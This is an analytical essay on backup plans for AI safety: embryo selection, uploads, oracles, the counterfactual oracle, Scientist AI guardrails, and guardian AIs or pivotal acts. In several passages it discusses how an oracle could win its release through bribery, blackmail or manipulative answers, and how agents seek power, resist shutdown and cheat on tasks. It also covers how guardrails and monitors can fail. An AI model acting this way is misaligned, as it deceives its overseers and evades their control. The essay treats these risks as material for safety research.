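The method that most interested MIRI was iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross those to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the new sperm and eggs to mature, so ten rounds might take about five years. At 11.5 IQ points a round, the total gain would be 115, but the true figure would be lower because the useful genetic variation runs out. Scientists would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, and the children might be only distantly related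 to the parents who raised them. According to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. Branwen thought the procedure might not be feasible for decades.

Embryo selection needs a halt that lasts for decades, because the children have to grow up. The first baby whose parents chose among embryos by scores for several traits was born in mid-2020, by Branwen's account, and will turn 25 in 2045. A child conceived today will reach that age in the early 2050s. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the slowdown ends with superintelligence in 2040, before either child turns 25.

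Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait, but they look weak. Yudkowsky doubted that any drug would make someone substantially smarter than Einstein. *SRG 4* reports that Bostrom was unenthusiastic about connecting brains to computers because implants carry serious health risks, the eyes and ears are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

### Copying brains

An upload would not have to grow up. If people could run one good researcher as software, they could make a thousand copies, and each copy, running at ten times normal speed, would do ten years' thinking in one year. That makes uploading the much better option when time is short, provided somebody can do it.

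The first step is scanning, in which microscopes have to record every neuron in a brain and the connections between them. Next comes modelling, in which researchers turn the images into simulated neurons that behave like the real ones. A wiring diagram is not enough, because it leaves out much of the chemistry and does not directly show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. Finally, a computer has to run the model.

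In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Researchers who simulated the diagram with simple model neurons could predict which cells make the fly extend its mouthparts toward sugar. In April 2025 another project, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. It also recorded the activity of many of those neurons, which is the kind of evidence modellers need. But a human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and fills about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

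Computing looks like the smaller problem, unless the simulation has to be very detailed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if fairly simple neurons were enough, and 10²² if the simulation had to follow the electrical activity within each cell. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵, so the simple version would need about a thousand chips, far fewer than some companies' data centres already have, and the detailed one would need about ten million.

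Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the order. Developers have AI that helps build its own successors, and they built it without scanning anyone's brain.

### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Smarter people would also be better at building unsafe AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an unsafe superintelligence needs 20 more years of research and a safe one needs 40. If smarter researchers double the speed of all research, the unsafe one takes 10 years and the safe one takes 20, so the unsafe one still comes first. To change the order, the researchers would have to speed up safety work more than twice as much as the rest.

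In *New Paper* (2013), MIRI said iterated selection might be the only enhancement, apart from uploading, powerful enough to change the odds substantially, but could not tell whether it would improve or worsen them. Many people can work on capable AI in parallel, while work on Friendly AI is harder to divide up, so a large supply of geniuses might help capable AI more.

Dai expected smarter people to find the danger more obvious. He also thought the gap in difficulty between safe and careless AI would look smaller to them, so they would be less tempted to cut corners. He is probably partly right, but seeing the danger does not end a race. The 1,224 people who signed July's open letter saw the danger while working for frontier developers.

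Giving the enhancement only to safety researchers could avoid the problem, but such a valuable technique would be very hard to keep secret. Someone at MIRI did imagine one with a 10% chance of causing cancer, which a few dedicated people might accept but the rest of the field might not. Embryo selection can't be restricted to safety researchers, because parents choose the embryos and the children choose their own careers. As one of Dai's readers pointed out, motivating very smart people to reduce AI risk is itself an alignment problem.

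### What could go wrong with uploads

An upload starts with a person's values, which an AI built from scratch might lack, but the upload may not keep them. The human brain did not evolve to be modified, and Yudkowsky noted that even a change in neurotransmitter balance can bring on schizophrenia. The risk of insanity grows as an enhanced mind moves further from the normal human range, and an insane mind with such abilities might build its own seed AI.

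Sane uploads could be dangerous too. In the discussion of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the introduction to a series of LessWrong posts on strategy, one participant credits Shulman with the insight that uploads could form a singleton, a single power with no rival able to oppose it. Thousands of copies of one person start with the same memories and aims, so they may find it much easier to trust one another than the members of any government or company do. A backup plan has to stop other people's AI. A group like this might be able to do that, but it would then be able to stop everyone else as well. One reader of Dai's 2011 thread proposed uploading some good people and letting them improve themselves. Another could think of very few candidates who would not abuse the power, and doubted that people could agree on who was good.

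The research might also go wrong before anyone is uploaded. Neuroscientists could learn enough about how the brain learns to build a brain-like (neuromorphic) AI without being able to copy a particular person. Such a system might have much of the brain's ability without its kindness. One reply to *AI Risk and Opportunity* recommended putting scanning first and concentrating on complete uploads of actual people. If the scans are ready before anyone can simulate neurons properly, the first minds to run could be human. That order would be hard to arrange, because neuroscientists have good medical reasons to study how neurons work and no reason to wait for a complete human scan.

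## Build AI that answers questions but does not act

Much of what people want from AI is information they can act on themselves, such as a cure for a disease, a proof, a forecast or the design of a power station. Most of the danger comes from systems that pursue goals in the world. Whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually do better with more resources and worse if somebody switches it off, so a capable agent has a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown even if nobody intended that. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. An AI with no goals in the world would have no reason to do any of this.

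An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, also looks practical when time is short, because its developers have to specify what counts as a correct answer but not what humanity values.

### A solver in a sandbox

In *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 LessWrong thread, readers proposed goals for an AI and tried to work out how each would go wrong. One participant, cousin_it, suggested a problem solver with no knowledge of the real world. It would run inside a simulated universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Its programmers would make it completely certain that nothing exists outside the grid, and give it the goal of writing the answer to a mathematically stated question at a chosen spot. They would run the simulation for many steps, stop it and read that spot.

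This certainty is meant to keep the AI safe, because an AI that assigns zero probability to an outside world has no reason to make plans about one. Other participants suggested ways the safeguard could fail. The solver might write helper programs that lack its certainty, and these might infer that an outside world exists and take over. A cosmic ray that flipped a cell would break the rules of the grid and give evidence of the hardware running it, though programmers could compute every cell twice and halt if the results differed. Dai asked why anyone needed the simulated universe, since a theorem prover could improve itself by writing a provably better prover and handing over to it.

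Kaj Sotala objected that a solver with no information about the world cannot say how to make money or translate a novel well. Its users must first turn each real problem into mathematics. *Asking Precise Questions*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, describes a hypothetical box as clever as a million Einsteins working together for a century on each question. The box can only search for the input that scores highest on a program the user supplies. Users could ask it for a program that beats a particular Go player despite a nine-stone handicap, but not for an analysis of an experiment. One participant doubted that scientists could yet state the main problems of nanotechnology or synthetic biology precisely enough for the box.

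The suggestion in Dai's thread for speeding up uploading relied on a solver like this. It might solve the protein folding and nanotechnology problems involved in scanning a brain. More ambitiously, it might work out the fine structure of one person's brain from the laws of physics, MRI scans and webcam videos. That is at least a formal question, but many different brains would probably fit the same videos, and the solver could not identify the right one.

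### Oracles, tools and services

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a long analysis of oracles that do have information about the world. They examined ways to confine an oracle, limit its abilities and shape its motives, and found problems with all of them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

The main trouble is that an oracle's answers affect the world, because people act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists some ways an oracle might get itself released, including bribery, blackmail, feigned kindness and answers that subtly steer events. An oracle could also cause harm without wanting to escape. One reader of the 2011 thread imagined an oracle that turns the neighbourhood into computers to answer one hard question, then alters people so that they ask easy ones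 as fast as possible.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in May 2012 that the Singularity Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. An agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, for a person to consider. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but does not drive the car.

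Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is safe because its programmers understand what makes a route good and its users can easily see whether a suggestion is sensible. A plan that relies on an unfamiliar technology could have millions of consequences. The tool could display only a few of them, and to pick the ones people care about, it would need much of the knowledge of human values that Karnofsky hoped to do without. This reply is strong for plans but weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a bridge will stand, where engineers already know which consequences matter.

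Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to keep the questions narrow. In 2019 he argued that people could have superintelligent abilities without building any single superintelligence. Under his "comprehensive AI services", one system might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop and test new services. Each would do a limited task and stop once it delivered the result. AI could then improve AI very quickly, but through many separate systems that people could inspect, rather than through one program rewriting itself. If Drexler is right, recursive self-improvement does not require a seed AI with goals of its own. His proposal makes agents less necessary but no harder to build, because somebody who had all these services could assemble an agent from them.

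### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted an oracle that would be safe even if it were extremely intelligent and would escape given an incentive. Their "counterfactual oracle" removes that incentive.

Suppose a company will make a profit of $6 million if no forecast appears. Forecasts influence investors and customers, so if people read one, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. An oracle that earns its reward by being right can then do best by choosing a forecast that makes itself true. It needs a number o for which

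o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o,

which gives o = 10.5. The oracle predicts $10.5 million, people read this, and the company makes $10.5 million. The same oracle might find some other message that gained it far more influence than that.

The counterfactual oracle works differently. It writes its answer, and a random device then decides whether to hide it. Say the chance of hiding is 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the machine switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. In the 1%, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the company reports its profit, compares this with the answer, and gives the oracle a score. If the score is 100 minus the square of the error, then

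expected reward = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (100 − (6 − o)²).

The profit in this formula is always 6, because the oracle earns a score only when nobody has seen its forecast. Answering 6 earns an expected reward of 1, while answering 10.5 earns about 0.8, because the self-fulfilling forecast is wrong when nobody reads it. A message that persuades its readers to release the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle's reward is fixed at zero whenever its answer is read. In the 1% of cases when nobody reads it, the message scores badly as a forecast. The size of that chance does not change which answer is best. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the real world to the oracle's reward.

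Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with 26 invented companies and a very small neural network. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts. When people did see them, profits were 30% higher than predicted, because the network was predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecasts. Such predictions are inconvenient for investors but useful as warnings. The oracle could predict an epidemic that would happen if nobody read the prediction, and people could then read it and prevent the epidemic.

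The oracle learns only from the 1% of answers that are hidden, so it needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 answers. People have to do without the hidden answers, because if they asked a second oracle instead, the first could anticipate this and adapt its answer to what they would read from the second. They also have to carry out whatever the question was about. For example, an oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases where its answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

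This assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer and that training produces a system whose only goal is a high score. The second assumption is a problem for every plan that relies on a limited goal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of answers, such as yes and no, none of which could plausibly get it released. People then get little information at a time, and they cannot safely get more by adding oracles. If two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, and nobody can check the first half before reading the second, the halves may combine into a dangerous message.

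### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have as much intelligence as possible, very few ways to affect the world, and no goals.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each a set of statements about what causes what. It weights them by

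weight of a theory ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | theory),

where L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down and the second factor is how probable the theory makes the data. Short theories that fit well therefore get the most weight. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y, averaged over all the theories by weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories fit everything known about a new drug equally well. One implies the drug is harmless. The other is one bit longer and implies it injures 30% of patients. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the system reports a 10% chance of injury. Ordinary training might settle on the shorter theory alone and report zero. Averaging matters most when predicting whether something dangerous will happen.

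Nobody can list all possible theories, so neural networks have to approximate both the world model and the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues propose to train the inference machine largely on examples that the world model generates. More computing power should then bring the inference machine's answers closer to the one correct probability, even without more data. They admit that researchers have tried these methods only on small, specialised theories and have yet to show that the methods work at the scale of the leading models.

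Several features are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training never depends on what people do with its answers. Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle. And a theory that contains a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, so ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. This last argument seems less reassuring than the others because it applies to the theories, while the answers come from a neural network that only approximates averaging over them. The network could have learned something that is in none of the theories.

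*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a formal argument about that network. Before training, software would relabel most of the text to record who made each claim, when and where, instead of treating the claim as true. The network would then learn to explain what people write without imitating them. After training, a guardrail would check each answer before release by having the same network estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm.

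The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) with and without the answer. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of some harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is

ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70,

and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5, say, would withhold it. A rise from one in a million to two in a million would give nearly the same difference, so the rule is strict about small risks.

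Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a network that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause a catastrophe, the network would have to understate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and training does not steer toward them because it gives no reward for the consequences of an answer. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors stay rare. If twenty answers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, the chance that all were wrong would be 10⁻²⁰. But one network gives all the answers, and a single misconception could make many of them wrong in the same direction. The proof also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the network.

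### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing Scientist AI's main components at scale.

So far LawZero has published mostly theory. In its formal argument, LawZero specifies what the relabelling software must do but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind the proof. In late November, the research listed on LawZero's website included no test of a complete Scientist AI.

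The experiment it did list is about ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise. When the researchers asked the models which sentence had been disturbed, the models often answered with perfect accuracy. Given a few examples, the models could also learn to tell blanking from noise. Since developers have used blanking during training, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently. This is a reason to want something like Scientist AI, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

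A simpler version of Scientist AI could arrive sooner. Bengio and colleagues planned from the start to first adapt an existing language model into a guardrail for other AI, then train a Scientist AI from scratch. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a guardrail for commercial models as the immediate goal. But a guardrail made from a language model would keep that model's tendency to imitate, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

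### Answers that nobody can check

The participants in *Asking Precise Questions* worried that the box might return a hundred pages of formal proof that no mathematician could understand. One recalled that after a computer helped prove the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, somebody took about two years to produce a version people could understand.

In mathematics, an answer that nobody understands is mostly an inconvenience, because a simple program can check the proof. No such program can check a recipe for a new organism, so people must either trust it or do without it. If they trust it, the oracle is in effect acting through them. Scientist AI is supposed to help by giving its reasons as plain-language statements, each with a probability, so that a user can question any step, but Bengio and colleagues expect some predictions to remain hard to interpret fully. Users could also refuse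 any recipe they don't understand, but this would limit how useful the oracle is to them, and rivals may be less careful.

### Theft

An oracle may be safe only because of the software around it. Bengio and colleagues explain how a short program could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The program asks the AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. A second copy of the AI could block such questions, but someone who steals the system can run it without the second copy.

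An agent would be at least as easy to steal, so the risk of theft is no reason to prefer agents. But developers of a powerful oracle need the same security as other frontier developers, and a government could seize the oracle by force. The sandboxed solver would be less useful to a thief because it knows nothing about the world, though it might be very good at breaking codes.

### Whether good answers add up to a good future

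Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, accepted that a perfect problem solver would do a lot of good, perhaps by solving protein folding or modeling the plasma in a fusion reactor. But he said such benefits "don't add up towards 'saving the world'", because technological progress makes it easier to ruin things permanently. Dai agreed and therefore did not count the sandboxed solver as a backup plan.

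One reply was that a box that could do a million years of human work in a minute should be able to achieve nearly anything people could achieve in a million years. Another was that curing diseases and designing stable institutions are technical problems too. These replies show that the answers could be enormously valuable, but people might still not ask the right questions before somebody else built an unsafe seed AI, and the same answers might help that person build it.

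Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue in which Alice keeps adding safeguards to an oracle and Bob keeps finding holes in them. In the end, the oracle may output only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A checker reduces each proof to a 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says the oracle is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Letting the oracle suggest which theorems about AI are worth proving would make it useful again, but would also give it a way to slip something harmful into the design of the next AI.

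Bob is too quick to assume that an oracle can give only a one-bit answer or a blueprint. A trustworthy estimate of the chance that a particular AI will turn on its makers would be neither, and it could persuade a government to stop a launch. Bengio and colleagues also want to ask a Scientist AI whether anybody can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. Asking whether it can be done is much safer than asking how, since people can act on a "no" by waiting. An oracle could therefore make delay or alignment research more likely to succeed, but Nesov seems right that it is not enough by itself.

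### The pull toward agents

Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that even if tools are safer, people will turn them into agents, because agents work better. One reason is speed. If a person needs five minutes to read and carry out each suggestion, a 1,000-step job takes more than 80 hours, however fast the AI is. The other reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn and think. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run and which line of thought to use computing power on, so it may also become better at answering questions than a system that only answers them.

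As a partial reply, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could calculate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and a separate network could propose the most informative ones for people to carry out. This would give the AI some of the advantage of choosing its own data without giving it a lasting goal. It would not reduce the 80 hours, because people would still have to do the experiments.

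As Branwen expected, the market has moved toward agents. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the leading companies were focusing on general-purpose agents. A year later, according to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged that most leading developers were still betting on agents, under pressure to make quick returns and cut costs. This doesn't prove that answer-only systems are too weak to be useful, since a company may choose an agent just to save on wages. But a developer who decides against building agents now loses sales as well as speed.

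LawZero hopes companies will keep their agents and add a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He plans to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Until they do, the guardrail is likely to be less capable than the agents that most need monitoring. It also protects people only from agents whose owners install it.

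## Use a limited AI to stop dangerous ones

A guardrail or an oracle can make its owner's AI safer, but others can still build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky illustrates this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) with a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

Several writers have therefore wanted to give a limited AI the job of stopping dangerous ones. It might do this once, or keep doing so for years while people decided what they wanted from a superintelligence. Its makers would have to specify what counts as a dangerous AI, what the system may do about one, and when it must stop, but they would not have to write down everything humanity values.

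### A shield

An early version of this idea appeared on LessWrong in 2010. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for an intelligence explosion) considers a world in which self-improving AI reaches a hardware or software limit. As an illustration, it supposes that a supercomputer of the day performs 10²⁰ operations a second and that working out humanity's CEV would take 10³⁶. A system that improved itself to 10²⁵ and then stalled would be 100,000 times as fast as the other supercomputers, perhaps enough to dominate the world, but 100 billion times too slow for CEV.

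The author wanted to use an AI of this middling strength to protect against dangerous ones. It would value keeping the world roughly as it is, and would mainly find and destroy AIs that grew too powerful too quickly, until the Singularity Institute had CEV ready. It would not be allowed to control more than a set amount of any of several thousand kinds of resource. Nobody would direct it from day to day, but people could veto certain changes to its code. Its makers could also publish the code before launch so that anyone could check it for a secret agenda.

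One reader doubted that the shield would be any easier to build than Friendly AI. The author replied that CEV might affect billions of people and call for redistributing most of the Earth's resources, whereas the shield would watch a few thousand AI researchers and occasionally cut off a laboratory's electricity. Another reader answered that the shield would have to spy on the whole world to find those researchers, and would need some way to enforce its decisions in countries that refused to cooperate. Every rule that protected people would also hinder the shield's main goal, so a capable planner would look for ways around the rules.

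The author proposed giving the AI a goal it could finish. It would reduce the chance of a dangerous launch to about 0.1% a year and then stop, or stop sooner if it reached a resource limit. At 0.1% a year, the risk still adds up to nearly 10% over a century. But a running machine always has some effect on the world, and one critic pointed out that "stop" is hard to define. The author suggested that the AI forecast the world with and without its planned action and compare the two over periods from seconds to years. This might catch accidental damage, but it helps less with the main job, because preventing everyone on Earth from building a superintelligence is itself an enormous effect, and somebody has to tell the AI which consequences of that are acceptable.

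People might also be unable to remove the shield. If there is a hard limit on how powerful any AI can become, and the shield is already close to it, people could have a safe successor ready, agree to switch to it, and still lack the power to remove the shield.

A reader in Dai's 2011 thread made a blunter suggestion. The reader argued that if safe AI is hard and seed AI is easy, the world needs a singleton, and whoever hopes to become one needs a lot of power very quickly. The reader would use advanced narrow AI to make a discovery that others could not easily copy, then begin taking over the world. The AI would do only technical work under its owners' command, which makes the machine safer but leaves everyone else at the owners' mercy. Someone else in the thread proposed a special unit for suppressing dangerous AI and was told that it sounded a lot like a terrorist cell.

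### A nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a guardian with much wider duties. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

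The Nanny must not change its goals, raise its own intelligence rapidly, or do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It should listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals. It must hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

Nobody gives the Nanny orders. The majority has a kind of veto, but the Nanny has to work out what people would oppose if they knew its plans. This is a small part of CEV, since the Nanny has to make the same correction Yudkowsky made for Fred and his diamond, but for several billion people.

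Goertzel argues that people cannot halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are becoming less able to monitor what others are building. He also doesn't want a permanent ban on new technology. So he would build a guardian AI, the Nanny, if it is much easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence. He thinks it is, because the Nanny doesn't redesign itself, and nobody knows how to make an AI keep its goals while it redesigns itself into something far cleverer.

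Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they thought a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel seems right that his design avoids one serious problem. But its makers would still have to explain terms like "threaten" and "oppose" to a machine that runs the world, and they might not get a chance to correct their mistakes. The duties about disease and scarcity make this worse by adding more goals that the Nanny could misinterpret, and it could stop dangerous AI without them.

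Goertzel also responded to the worry that almost any capable agent will seek power. He thought the argument applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. This is unconvincing, because a system instructed to stay in charge for 200 years has a reason to gather resources and prevent its own removal even if only people might switch it off. He is more convincing when he admits that the Nanny could misread its goals, including the instruction to be open-minded about misreading them, and asks whether the alternatives are any better.

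Either the most powerful governments would have to install the Nanny together, or one party would have to do it without asking the rest. In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a Nanny that holds back superintelligence forever. People who want only a temporary Nanny could end up with a permanent one by mistake.

### One large task

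Yudkowsky came to favour a system with much less independence. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, describes an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in space, time and effort. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job takes. The opposite is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement, as an AI running CEV would.

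The AI must not overdo its task. In an example from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), users tell it to paint all cars pink, and it must do so without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. Explaining a task like this should be easier than explaining everything people value, though perhaps not by much. Arbital suggests that limiting the AI to such tasks might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

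Alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether an AI's users should have to give every order. He thought consulting people about each decision would soon make the AI too slow to compete. Instead, he thought it could usually predict their instructions, and its mistakes would be mostly harmless. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to get an AI to make a burrito with few side effects than to get one to predict everything people would want. If the AI has only one job, Christiano's point about speed matters less, unless the job involves thousands of urgent decisions.

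Yudkowsky would use the limited AI to perform a "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict, to stop people from stretching it to cover whatever they already want to work on. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify, because neither makes anyone else's AI less dangerous. Preventing all hostile superintelligences would qualify, even if the effect was temporary.

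A limited AI could also be used to upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, giving each about 190 years to think in a single week. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would work much faster than everyone else. One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* preferred this to plans for destroying computer chips. It would also make uploading available sooner, with the usual risk that what the AI learns about brains helps somebody build a brain-like AI.

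The LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argues that delay alone does not count as a pivotal act. One commenter added that delay can count when it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if people have a method that will succeed provided they survive that long.

The users of a task AI also face constant temptation, because they can give it a selfish order at any time, including just after it has removed everyone who could have stopped them. The makers of a sovereign could misuse their position while they build it, but afterwards it acts on its own.

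### Strength and safety

All these proposals need an AI strong enough to stop every rival and safe enough to run. Yudkowsky thinks an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone would be too weak to stop them. His usual example of an act that would stop them, which he calls a pivotal act, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses it in *AGI Ruin* as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and does not recommend doing it.

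The argument is that people cannot stop other developers themselves, because those developers do not want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as anyone who would like to stop them. An AI that could do it would therefore have to find and carry out plans that its makers could not have devised, in a complicated world where people might resist. An AI with those abilities could also kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while the engineers' design holds. The makers also could not train the AI on the real task, because they could not let it fail a thousand times at shutting down the world's chips. They would have to train it on harmless tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a dangerous one.

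Some invented numbers show what is at issue. The chance that the plan works is

chance that the AI does as intended × chance that it can stop all rivals.

A weak AI might score 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%. A very strong one might score 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. An AI in between might score 0.50 × 0.30, or 15%, enough to make it a reasonable backup plan. Yudkowsky in effect claims that no such in-between AI exists, because the first number falls too low before the second becomes high enough to be useful. He offers no proof, but he points out that people have looked for a weak pivotal act for years and found none.

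He would accept an AI that performed the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which is a much lower standard than CEV requires. But he thinks meeting even this standard involves nearly all the difficulty of alignment. If he is right, choosing a limited task saves little work. MIRI spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, and its governance researchers now propose a treaty.

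The argument is strongest against an AI that has to do everything by force. A modest AI that gave governments convincing evidence of danger might lead them to shut down the dangerous projects themselves. Yudkowsky dismisses a version in which a language model posts well-argued comments on social media, which would indeed not stop anyone. But a major government persuaded by the evidence could use its power to enforce a shutdown. One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* commented that plans need some mixture of technical and political ability, and that having less of one means needing more of the other.

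### Critch's case against planning to act alone

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that an unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build one if the world allows it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer with a safe AI should use it to shut down the others by force. His main objection is about the years before anyone acts.

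A company with this plan would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its employees would distrust one another too, because any newcomer with doubts might betray the plan. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a rival could stop them or prepare a defence.

Rivals would hear about the plan, since people change jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would have more reason to take risks to finish first. So a plan to end the race could make the race more dangerous, even if nobody carried it out. Secrecy would not help much, because a leaked secret plan to attack competitors is more alarming than a public one.

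Critch thinks the supporters of a pivotal act wrongly assume that the developer has to do everything itself. Before the developer has a superintelligence, it will probably have other surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate AI. He even wants humanity to have a way to disable computers in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare it. The chip controls in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would let two governments stop the chips, come close to what he describes.

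A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* objected that Critch lists the problems with acting alone but never shows that they are worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch replied that a pivotal act cannot happen without a lead-up, so its supporters have to take into account the panic it causes before it happens. Another reader remarked that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and thought supporters were more pessimistic about persuading global institutions.

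Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Amodei called for a slowdown after the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows that people respond to evidence. But so far no developer has slowed down by more than weeks or months, and the great powers have not agreed to a halt. If an unsafe seed AI is a year away, the legitimate route may well be too slow.

### Many small changes

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gave an "AI immune system" as an example of what many actors might do together. The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices could shut down computers that seem to be running rogue AI. Different companies and states would design, build and install the parts. This would be harder to coordinate than a single act, but it would not change the whole world at once, and no one group would appear to be seizing control.

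Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. The same questions apply to any treaty that restricts AI, but they are more serious for the immune system because its devices would act automatically. Another participant argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. A false alarm could also be disastrous if it led the network to disable computers in another nuclear-armed country.

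A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* defended Critch's approach more generally by comparing AI to a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next. A team of heroes might rescue a failing reactor, but nobody would design a station that relied on them. Another commenter answered that AI is too unlike past technologies for such a general rule to be much comfort, and that it will destroy the world without some deliberate, major action.

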